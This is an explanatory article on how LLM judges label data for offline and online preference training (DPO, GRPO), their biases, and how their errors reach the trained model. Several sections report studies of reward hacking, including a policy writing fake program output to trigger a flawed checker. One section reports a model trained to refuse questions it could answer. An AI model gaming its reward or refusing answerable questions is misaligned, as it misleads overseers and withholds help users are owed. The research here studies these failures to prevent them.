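# What offline and online preference training each require of the judge that labels the data

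## How a judge labels data in offline and online training

After a chat model is pretrained on a large body of text, post-training shapes how it answers. Much of post-training relies on preferences. A rater compares two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the better one. The raters in early systems were people, but people are slow and expensive, so developers now often use another model as the judge. The judge may compare responses once, before training starts (offline training), or keep comparing them while the model learns from its judgments (online training).

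### The policy, the preference pair and the judge

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and a whole response as a trajectory. Multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens gives π(y|x), the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x.

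A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels usually come from a judge, which is any model that scores or ranks responses for training. There are two kinds of judge.

A scalar reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it to a set of comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

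The other kind of judge is a language model that receives instructions and one or more responses, and writes a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) distinguishes answer-only judges, which output just "A" or "B", from thinking judges, which write their reasoning first. A written verdict can still yield a graded score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges rate responses from 0 to 9 and took the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each.

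### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the standard way to train on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it with this loss, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

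Here x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one. π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. Each fraction measures how much more likely the policy is to write a response than the reference model is. The constant β sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to the reference model.

The formula condenses an older two-stage method, which fits a reward model to comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the policy's scores under that model, with a penalty weighted by β for drifting from the reference. Under that penalty, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so β log(π/π_ref) can replace the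 reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model during training, but a judge must still label the pairs.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −110. Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some updates, the policy gives the two responses log-probabilities of −115 and −125, so the chosen response has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 15. The difference of 20, times β, is 2, so σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss has dropped to 0.13. The pair now has less effect on the policy's weights, because the gradient contains the factor σ(−2) = 0.12, down from 0.5 at the start.

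Swapping the labels without changing the policy raises the loss to 2.13 and the factor to 0.88, so the same two responses push the policy strongly in the opposite direction. The judge affects the formula only by deciding which response is labeled as chosen, so a narrow win counts the same as a decisive one.

### Online DPO and GRPO

The DPO loss doesn't restrict who wrote the responses or when, so Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were able to use it online in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At every step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy. They wrote that having people label at that pace would be prohibitively expensive. Earlier methods had used a scalar reward model to bring new responses into DPO. Guo and colleagues instead prompted a large language model directly, which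 let them change the criteria by editing the prompt. When they told the judge to prefer very short responses, the policy's average response shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40. They gave the judge each pair in both orders because language models tend to favour a response for its position.

That method treats the judge's verdict as a constant when computing the gradient, so the policy gets no direct information about how the judge works. It learns what the judge rewards by trial, from individual verdicts.

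Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the other common online method, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the judge scores each, and every response receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. With scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3, the mean is 5 and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales small differences to match large ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, leaves out the division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores barely vary. Without the division, the second set of scores gives advantages of +0.1,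 0, 0 and −0.1. The size of the judge's score differences then matters as well as their order, whereas in DPO only the order matters.

### One training step in each regime

In offline training, the judge labels a set of responses before the first training step, and the labels are saved to a file. At each step, the trainer draws a batch of pairs from the file, computes the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model, evaluates the loss and updates the policy's weights. The policy generates no responses during training, and the judge doesn't need to keep running.

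*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an online training pipeline. At each step, a generator with the policy's latest weights writes several responses to each prompt, and the judge scores them. For DPO, the trainer pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, while for GRPO it computes advantages over the whole group. The trainer then updates the policy and copies the new weights to the generator for the next step.

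An offline judge scores text that existed before training, so its labels don't affect what it scores. An online judge scores responses from a policy that its own earlier scores have shaped. By step 500, the policy has been through 499 rounds of those scores. If the judge overrates responses that open by complimenting the user, the policy produces more of them, and the judge then has more of them to score. The same fault would also distort an offline judge's labels, but that judge never scores the responses that result.

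Online training creates another mismatch when the judge is a scalar reward model. Developers usually train the reward model on comparisons of responses from other models, then apply it to a policy whose responses become less like those as training continues. Guo and colleagues describe this as the most common practice in training on human feedback.

### Three properties behind the word "offline"

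"Offline" often means three things at once: the responses are fixed, the labels are fixed, and other models wrote the responses. These don't always occur together, so Zhao and colleagues use two pairs of terms. On-policy and off-policy describe the source of the responses, while offline and online describe whether the dataset is fixed.

Authorship, meaning which model wrote the responses, is the easiest factor to separate. The original DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model, so the starting policy writes them, and the offline runs of Lanchantin and colleagues also use the starting policy's own responses. In *Olmo 3*, by contrast, the reasoning model trained on 200,000 fixed pairs in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote every chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected one. No judge compared them, since the larger model's response was chosen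 by rule. Authorship affects how close the labelled text is to what the policy would write. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large, an older language model, gave clearly lower probability to summaries written by a different model than to its own. Even a dataset that the starting policy wrote becomes out of date, because the policy changes with the first update.

Anyone who holds a fixed set of responses can relabel it when a better judge becomes available or an audit finds a fault. Raychev and colleagues, for example, had a 32-billion-parameter judge relabel pairs of Reddit stories that readers' votes had already ranked, though they used the result to train smaller judges rather than a policy. Fixed responses break the loop between the policy and the judge even if the labels change. Keeping the labels fixed as well provides a known, finite list of judgments to inspect.

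Semi-online training lies between offline and online training. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the whole range with one parameter, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the generator. Training is online when s = 1 and offline when s is infinite. They tried values of 5, 10 and 100, and found that semi-online DPO performed close to fully online DPO and well ahead of offline DPO. A larger s delays the effect of the judge's scores on the responses it labels, because the generator is refreshed every s steps instead of every step.

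### How many judgments each regime needs

A current offline dataset holds a few hundred thousand pairs, and a judge may have labelled only some of them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the data for the DPO stage of one Olmo 3 model: 125,000 pairs labelled by the size of the model that wrote each response, 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a DPO run of 1,000 steps with 128 pairs each used no judge, again because model size decided the labels.

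Online runs need a judgment for every new response or pair.

| Run | Method | Calculation | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 data, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* | Offline DPO | GPT-judged pairs only | 125,000 pairs |
| Raychev and colleagues | Online DPO | 192 prompts × 2 orders × about 460 steps | about 177,000 verdicts |
| Guo and colleagues | Online DPO | 128 per step × about 2,000 steps, enough for a visible change in behaviour | about 256,000 samples |
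| Liu and colleagues | GRPO | 1,024 per step × 1,200 steps, and × 8 if the batch counts prompts | 1.2 to 9.8 million scores |
| *DeepSeekMath* | GRPO | 144,000 questions × 64 responses, for one pass | about 9.2 million scores |

A small online DPO run thus makes about as many judgments as a large offline dataset needs, while GRPO runs make ten to a hundred times more. In online training, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 instruction prompts for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, so the judge had to score new responses on 48,000 prompt visits. Offline training on the same prompts requires labelling each one only once. Semi-online training for the same number of steps needs as many judgments as online training, but the responses for a whole interval can be generated and scored in parallel.

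At one minute each, one person would need about a working year to check all 125,000 judged pairs and some 80 years to check 9.8 million scores. Offline labels are easy to check by sampling. A person can read a thousand random pairs in about 17 hours and estimate the judge's error rate on the training labels to within roughly three percentage points before the policy trains on them. An online sample of the same size measures the error rate only for the steps it came from, and the responses at step 1,000 may look quite different from those at step 100.

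An offline judge can take weeks, vote several times on each pair or reason at length, because no training run is waiting for its labels. Online training also needs a fast judge, because every update has to wait for it. The most careful 8-billion-parameter judge of Liu and colleagues wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per score. They gave their reasoning judges 32 graphics processors, as many as the policy's own training used, and a full run still took about 120 hours. Judging in pairs is slower still, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and it took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. Raychev and colleagues found that majority votes over several verdicts made their thinking judges slightly more accurate, but they used a single verdict per presentation order in training to save computation. In the reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3*, the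 judge that scores chat responses is a 32-billion-parameter model with its thinking mode off.

### The claim to test

In offline training, the judge labels responses that were not produced to score well with it. Its errors reach the policy only through a fixed list of labels, so the main concern is errors that consistently lean one way. In online training, the policy's responses drift towards whatever the judge scores highly. These include adversarial outputs, which earn high scores by exploiting the judge's errors without being better. The judge's exploitation surface, the set of errors that the policy has a chance to learn from during training, is therefore wider than in offline training and keeps changing. This is the basis for the claim that offline training mainly needs unbiased labels, while online training needs a judge that withstands adversarial outputs. The claim would be wrong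 if policies trained on fixed pairs also learned to exploit the judge to a serious degree, or if ordinary bias caused most of the harm in online training.

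## Which judge errors reach the trained model

Static accuracy is the share of a fixed test set on which a judge agrees with the reference labels. It counts all errors equally, even though their effects on a policy can differ greatly. An error does more damage if it follows a pattern that the policy can learn, and more still if the policy can write new responses that trigger it. Two made-up judges illustrate the difference. Both label the same 10,000 pairs of responses, all written by the starting policy.

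### Two judges and 10,000 pairs

Judge A has a length bias. In 4,000 of the pairs, the two responses are almost equally good, and judge A always picks the longer one. It labels the other 6,000 pairs correctly. If length is unrelated to quality in this dataset, the longer response is better in half of the near ties. Judge A therefore gets 2,000 labels wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. The longer response wins all 4,000 near ties and half of the remaining pairs, so length alone predicts 70% of the labels.

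Judge B makes only one kind of mistake. It scores one type of worthless response, say a set of impressive headings with nothing under them, above everything else. The starting policy writes that type once in 10,000 responses, so the 10,000 pairs, which contain 20,000 responses, include about two of them. Judge B therefore mislabels about two pairs, and its accuracy is 99.98%.

Judge A is a much worse choice for offline training. Each of its wrong labels does little harm by itself, because the two responses are nearly equal, but together its labels teach the policy to prefer length. Length is a spurious feature here, one that predicts the label although nobody meant to train for it. Even the 2,000 near ties that judge A labels correctly push the policy towards longer responses, and static accuracy still credits the judge for them. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% win rate corresponds to a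 lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, so a reward model that used only length would score the longer response 0.85 points higher. A judge that made its 2,000 errors at random would have the same accuracy, but its errors would mostly weaken the training signal rather than push the policy in a particular direction.

Judge B contributes two bad labels to the same file. DPO trains on each of them once per pass, with smaller updates each time. In the earlier DPO example, the chosen response gained 5 in log-probability, a factor of about 148. If every response of the worthless type gained that much, the type's share would rise from 0.01% to about 1.5%. This estimate is pessimistic. Later passes only repeat the same two labels.

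### The same judges in online training

In online training, judge B's error can compound. The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, which multiplies each response type's starting share by exp(score/β), shows how large the effect could become. Suppose judge B gives the worthless type a score of 10 and correctly scores two equally common types of ordinary response 5 and 4. At β = 1, the three weights are 0.0001 × e¹⁰ = 2.2, 0.5 × e⁵ = 74.2 and 0.5 × e⁴ = 27.3, so the worthless type has 2% of the total. At β = 0.5, the exponents double and its share rises to 80%.

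If the worthless type truly deserves 0, the average true score starts at 4.5 and ends as follows.

| β | Worthless share with judge B | True score with judge B | True score with an accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.63 | 4.73 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3.99 | 4.81 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.00 | 4.88 |

Developers lower β to let the policy improve further, which works with an accurate judge, but with judge B it ruins the policy by favoring worthless responses. These start out 5,000 times rarer than the type that scores 5, but judge B scores them five points higher. That lead multiplies their share relative to the other type by 148 at β = 1 and by 22,000 at β = 0.5, so they become the more common of the two once β drops below about 0.59.

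An online run also samples enough responses to trigger the error repeatedly. At 8,000 responses a step, the worthless type appears about once a step. Suppose one appears in a GRPO group of eight, alongside four responses that score 5 and three that score 4. Its advantage is +2.56, while the responses that score 5 get −0.13, so training on that group lowers the probability of its best answers. Any increase in the worthless type's share makes it more likely to be sampled again.

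Judge A also does harm online. It keeps picking the longest responses as the policy's responses grow, and their length is no longer limited by the longest response in a fixed dataset. But judge A uses length only to decide near ties, so it never ranks a worthless response above a good one. Judge B can therefore be worse online, even though it makes one thousandth as many errors.

### Low error and high regret

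Judge B is an example of what *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) calls error-regret mismatch, in which a reward model has low error on the data but the policy that maximizes it has high regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's true performance and the best possible performance, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible performance.

They prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret if every response has some probability in the data. In a summary of the paper for the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives a threshold for the error that is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. For the three response types above, with no drift penalty, keeping regret below 10% requires an average error of less than about 0.000007 of the range of true scores. Judge B's average error is 0.0002, almost thirty times that. Individual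 responses from a language model are far rarer than one in 10,000, so in practice no reward model will meet the threshold.

They also prove that for any fixed level of error, some realistic datasets allow high regret. If a bad policy's responses together make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error, a reward model can overrate those responses, be right about everything else, and stay within that error. In Fluri's example, a chatbot's reward model has learned to penalize instructions for building a bomb. Harmful answers can come in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will contain hardly any examples of some of them. The reward model can score such a style highly with almost no increase in training error. If the permitted error is 1% and there are 100 bad policies with no responses in common, every dataset allows high regret,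 because none can give each policy's responses more than a 1% share.

The result holds even with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, as long as every prompt has a bad response that the starting policy is unlikely enough to write.

These worst-case results show that a dangerous reward model can fit the data, but they don't show how often training produces one. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. Even so, a high score on test responses from the starting policy can't certify a judge for responses that this policy almost never writes.

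### Coverage, and what the DPO loss leaves open

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that offline DPO can fail on responses outside the labelled data, even though it has no judge in the loop. The paper compares the coverage DPO needs with the coverage needed by online reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to the same pairs. Coverage is how well the responses in the dataset represent those that the trained policy might produce.

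Global coverage limits how many times more likely any policy could make any response than the starting policy does. In effect, the starting policy must give every possible response a reasonable probability. Local coverage sets this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy. KL divergence, the usual measure of drift, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses the trained policy generates. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, and that local coverage is enough for the online method if the reward model's scores are bounded.

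The difference comes from the DPO loss, which depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. If the policy halves the probability of both responses in a pair, the loss stays the same, and the freed probability can go to any response outside the data. Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses, one of which the starting policy never generates. A DPO policy can fall slightly short of the true rewards of the other two and give the leftover probability to the third. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 points on both leaves about 10% for the third response, and a shortfall of 0.1 points leaves 63%. The online method measures drift on the responses the policy is currently generating, so this third response would incur an infinite penalty.

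In offline training, judge B can't reward a worthless response that isn't in the file, so the policy can exploit the judge's errors only on the responses it labelled. The trained policy can still write responses that nobody labelled, even if every label is correct. On those responses, β log(π/π_ref) acts as a reward model that no judge ever checks.

The online guarantee does not rule out judge B either. It bounds lost performance by the reward model's typical error multiplied by the coverage limit. At β = 0.5, the policy trained on judge B's scores writes the worthless type nearly 8,000 times as often as the starting policy did. The judge's root-mean-square error is 0.1, so the bound is roughly 800 on a scale that runs from 0 to 5. The ruined policy's KL divergence is only about 6.9, while ordinary DPO models reached 45 and 69 in the summarization experiments of Song and colleagues, who note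 that a bounded divergence can permit exponentially large probability ratios.

Hybrid preference optimization modifies DPO by keeping its loss on the fixed pairs and adding a drift penalty computed on fresh responses from the policy. No judge needs to score those responses, so the method constrains the policy on responses outside the fixed pairs without exposing it to more of the judge's errors. For a summarization model with 2.8 billion parameters, it cut the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, with GPT-4 as evaluator, from 44% to 50.5%.

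Labelling fresh responses also helps because each round's policy improves the coverage for the next. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares the number of labels needed to come within a distance ε of the optimal policy's parameters. Beyond the minimum that both methods need, offline DPO requires a factor of 1/ε², while DPO on the policy's own responses requires a factor that grows only with ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and about 5, though the saving is useful only if training on the labels leads to the right optimum.

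### Unbiased labels can still mislead

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that some earlier proofs against DPO, including that of Song and colleagues, depend on unlikely events. They prove that failures also occur under more ordinary conditions, where rewards are bounded and the best policy is close to the starting one. They identify two types of reward hacking in offline training, both caused by responses that the dataset covers thinly.

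Type I reward hacking occurs when a poor response looks good by chance. A response that is one point worse than its rival wins 27% of the time. If it appears in only one pair and wins, no other label contradicts the result, and DPO raises its probability. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three possible responses in which a single comparison of this kind misleads DPO, no matter how many other pairs the dataset contains and even though it covers the best response well. The trained policy has at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 below the best policy on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

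Type II occurs when a good response looks bad by chance. The starting policy is already the best available, but the dataset rarely includes its best response, and the few labels for that response happen to mark it as worse. Training then makes the policy worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Both failures can occur while the policy stays close to its starting point.

The labels in these proofs follow the true preferences without bias, so the claim that offline training mainly needs unbiased labels is incomplete. Labels on rare responses must also be individually reliable, or numerous enough for chance errors to cancel out. The proofs also suggest that judge B's two bad labels could matter more than estimated above. But they describe a policy that fully minimizes the loss, and a language model is usually trained for only a few passes over its pairs.

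Rashidinejad and Tian propose POWER, a training objective that is pessimistic about poorly covered responses, to counter type I. To counter type II, they add dynamic labels, which change during training so that untrustworthy pairs gradually stop affecting the policy. Together, the two methods beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

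The 80% figure for judge B describes where training would end if it ran long enough. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens before that point in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They studied policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, in which the push on a response is proportional to its advantage times its current probability. They sort a judge's errors by their effect on true quality.

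| The judge's error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a bad response above the best one | Harmful | The highest score now belongs to a bad response |
| Gives a middling score to a bad response that is more common than the best one | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on the bad response |
| Misjudges a response but still scores it below the policy's average | Usually harmless | Training lowers its probability anyway |
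| Misjudges a response that the starting policy hardly ever writes | Harmless in a short enough run | Its low probability keeps the push small |
| Scores a mediocre, common response too low | Helpful | The policy moves past it to better ones |

Some judge errors can help training. If a mediocre response is far more common than the best one, policy gradient first raises the mediocre response's probability, making the best response even rarer. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay learning the best response for an arbitrarily long time, so a judge that wrongly marks the mediocre response down can speed up learning. They found a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model, giving half credit for each could leave it satisfying only the easy one, while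 rewarding only fully correct responses could lead it to learn both.

Judge B belongs in the first and fourth rows of the table. At the start, the push on its worthless type is about 450 times weaker than the push on the type that scores 5 (0.0001 × 5.5 against 0.5 × 0.5). The policy would first move towards good answers, and a short run might end before the worthless type became noticeable. The proof of harmlessness covers only a limited training time, and for it to cover a longer time, the initial probability must be exponentially smaller. The proof also assumes a very simple policy with one prompt. In the same model, raising the probability of one response can also raise the probability of others with similar features, so a rare type may become more common because it resembles good responses.

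In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such cases by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic answers. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy learned to write fake program output with an arbitrary number in it, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy mostly kept its correct reasoning and put the word in front, and accuracy levelled off below that of a run without the planted error. With three-word phrases as triggers, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was initially and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. Rare phrases spread if they went with correct answers, but faded and did no damage if they went with wrong ones.

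That last result suggests that judge B is not a realistic threat, since its trigger never accompanies a good answer. But the checker used by Egashira and colleagues could not reward a triggered response more than a correct one, while judge B scores it twice as high as the best ordinary response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested an incentive closer to judge B's by adding a bonus to a normal judge's score for features such as particular words or self-praise. GRPO exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. On an instruction-following dataset, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words, which were slightly more common in successful responses, at step 116, and a bonus for self-praise, which was more common in failures, at step 478. Wang and colleagues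 suspect that in the other two settings the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the policy to discover in time. An error like judge B's is thus a danger mainly in long runs with a weak drift penalty, or where the worthless type shares features with good responses.

Accepting wrong answers can also do more harm than rejecting correct ones. In the runs of Egashira and colleagues, wrongly rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every answer in English and the Qwen model had to switch to Chinese. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves a similar asymmetry for best-of-N selection, in which a judge picks one of N responses. If the judge rejects some right answers but accepts no wrong ones, a larger N still brings the selection close to perfect, but accepting some wrong answers limits its accuracy. For example, when half of the responses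 are right and the judge accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, no N can raise the share of right selections above 91%. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers and judges and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow training, while wrong acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger can stop its progress or make it collapse.

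### An accuracy measure that allows for harm

Shang and colleagues turned their classification into a test for reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a worse response outscores the better one. Their harm-aware accuracy forgives the error if every worse response still scores below the policy's average for that prompt, since training would then push those responses down regardless. A test example counts as correct when

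$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\{\, r(x, y^+),\ \bar V(x) \,\}$$

where y⁺ is the better response, the y⁻ are the worse ones, r is the judge's score and V̄(x) is the average score of the policy's own responses to prompt x. Suppose that average is 5. A judge that gives the better response 3 and the worse one 4 makes an error under the ordinary measure but not under this one. If the scores are 5.5 and 6, both measures count it. Because V̄ depends on the policy, the same reward model can get different results for different policies.

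One study trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the gold evaluator, the judge that stands in for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help.

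The new measure wouldn't catch judge B. The two mislabelled pairs would still count as errors, because a score of 10 is well above the policy's average, but they would be only two in 10,000. Weighting by probability would make them count for even less. Finding such an error takes a deliberate search for responses that the judge overrates.

### Errors that spread to new prompts

A judge's error on a training prompt matters most if it changes how the policy answers other prompts. Yue and Vance (2026) measured this in 814 online runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always received 0.5.

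Errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary code with no pattern to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, which the policy had memorized, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, no better than chance. Errors about the form of an answer did spread. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs, and judge A would have the same effect.

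Judge errors spread most when they concentrate on one kind of question. Among 750 training questions, one judge with a strict threshold rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model said "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals that it had known but that weren't in the training data. When Yue and Vance blocked that phrase, the model got 94% of the refused questions right, so it still had the knowledge. To check whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, they took a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key and changed only those verdicts. The model refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

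This is a serious failure in online training that involves no adversarial output. The judge had an ordinary bias against one category of question, and the policy learned to refuse that category systematically. Wrong rejections usually only slow learning, but here the policy could answer "I don't know" and always earn half a point. Online training therefore needs a judge that is fair to each kind of prompt as well as one that withstands adversarial outputs. Overall accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know" answers didn't reveal the problem, because the model refused less often on other kinds of question. With a majority vote of five equally strict judges, one model still lost 85% of its answers in the category and the other lost 95%, because the judges shared the same bias.

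## Labelling a fixed dataset

A team that labels a fixed dataset can test its judge, correct the labels and test again before training starts. Teams usually choose a judge, measure its biases, correct them, remove or relabel the pairs that remain doubtful, and then check a sample by hand.

### Choosing the judge

Agreement with human labels is the obvious way to compare candidate judges, but a judge can do badly on it because of a bias that is easy to remove. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, reanalysed about 65,000 verdicts from four datasets with a regression that estimates several biases at once. It models the log-odds that a judge picks the response shown first as

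$$\gamma\,(s_1 - s_2) + \beta_{\text{pos}} + \beta_{\text{len}}L + \beta_{\text{fam}}F$$

Here s₁ and s₂ are quality scores for the models that wrote the two responses, and γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality. L compares the lengths of the responses, and F marks whether one of them comes from the judge's own model family. The three β coefficients measure the judge's bias towards the response shown first, length and its own family. In a version without the order term, Mixtral-8x7B was the second least sensitive of 20 judges on the UltraFeedback dataset, but with the term it ranked 15th. It therefore makes sense to measure order bias before rejecting a judge as insensitive.

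If all the judges and all the writers belong to the same two families, the regression can't separate a family bias from a real difference in quality. Adding a judge from a third family solves this.

The choice of judge also affects how to evaluate the trained policy. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that score a "student" model trained on data from the same judge or a related model. For a pair of judges, they calculate the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's rate is 20% above it. The leakage score is the average of this percentage over both judges' students.

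For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the students had copied responses written by those models, but 5.2% when the models had only labelled pairs for DPO. Labels therefore pass on much less of a judge's preferences than its own writing does, but still enough to bias the results in the policy's favour if the same judge evaluates it. In the copying experiments, switching to a judge from the same series as the writer reduced the score to 8.9%, and switching to one from an older series by the same company reduced it to 2.8%. The effect also varies by model pair, and was close to zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3. An evaluator from an unrelated family is safer than one related to the judge that labelled the data.

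### Measuring and correcting the judge's biases

| Bias | Test | Correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of presentation | Judge each pair in both orders and count the verdicts that change | Keep pairs with the same winner both times, or randomize the order | Twice as many verdicts and fewer pairs, or more random errors |
| Length | Count how often the longer response wins, then repeat with matched lengths | Regenerate responses to a length budget, or balance the labels by length | Extra generation and altered content, or discarded pairs |
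| Formatting | Remove the formatting, keep the content and judge again | Label the plain versions, then train on the originals | One rewrite per response, and no credit for useful formatting |
| Own or related model | Compare the judge's win rates with those of people or unrelated judges | Change the judge, or calibrate it on human labels | A second judge or a set of human labels |

Order bias is large in current judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of news summaries in both orders. Swapping the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, with the article placed first or last in the prompt. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found an average swap error of 31% across eight judges, with none below 24%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found rates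 of 25%, 44% and 76% for three smaller models.

The direction of the bias also varies between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second response, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral. The prompt's layout can also reverse the bias. Zarei and colleagues found that when the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the first in both orders for 7% of pairs and the second for 26%. A bias test is therefore valid only for the exact prompt that will produce the labels. The summaries in pairs with changed verdicts were also barely more alike than those in other pairs, so text similarity can't identify which pairs need rechecking.

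Keeping only the pairs with a consistent winner leaves fewer labels but doesn't make them less accurate, at least in the regression model above. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time. Consider a pair where, without that bias, it would pick the better response 73% of the time. With the bias, it picks the better response 96% of the time when that response comes first and 23% when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge picks the same winner in both orders for 25% of such pairs, and 88% of those winners are correct. Without the bias, it would do so for 61% of the pairs, with the same 88% correct.

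Showing each pair once, in a random order, takes fewer judge calls. The same judge would then be right 60% of the time, the average of 96% when the better response comes first and 23% when it comes second, and its errors would favour neither response. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders also removes the position bias, but Liu and colleagues show in *OSCAR* that it makes the scores less sensitive to quality. Near a tie, the sensitivity is multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the judge's net preference for first place between equal responses. For this judge D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so 36% of the sensitivity remains. This loss matters if a later step uses the size of the score differences.

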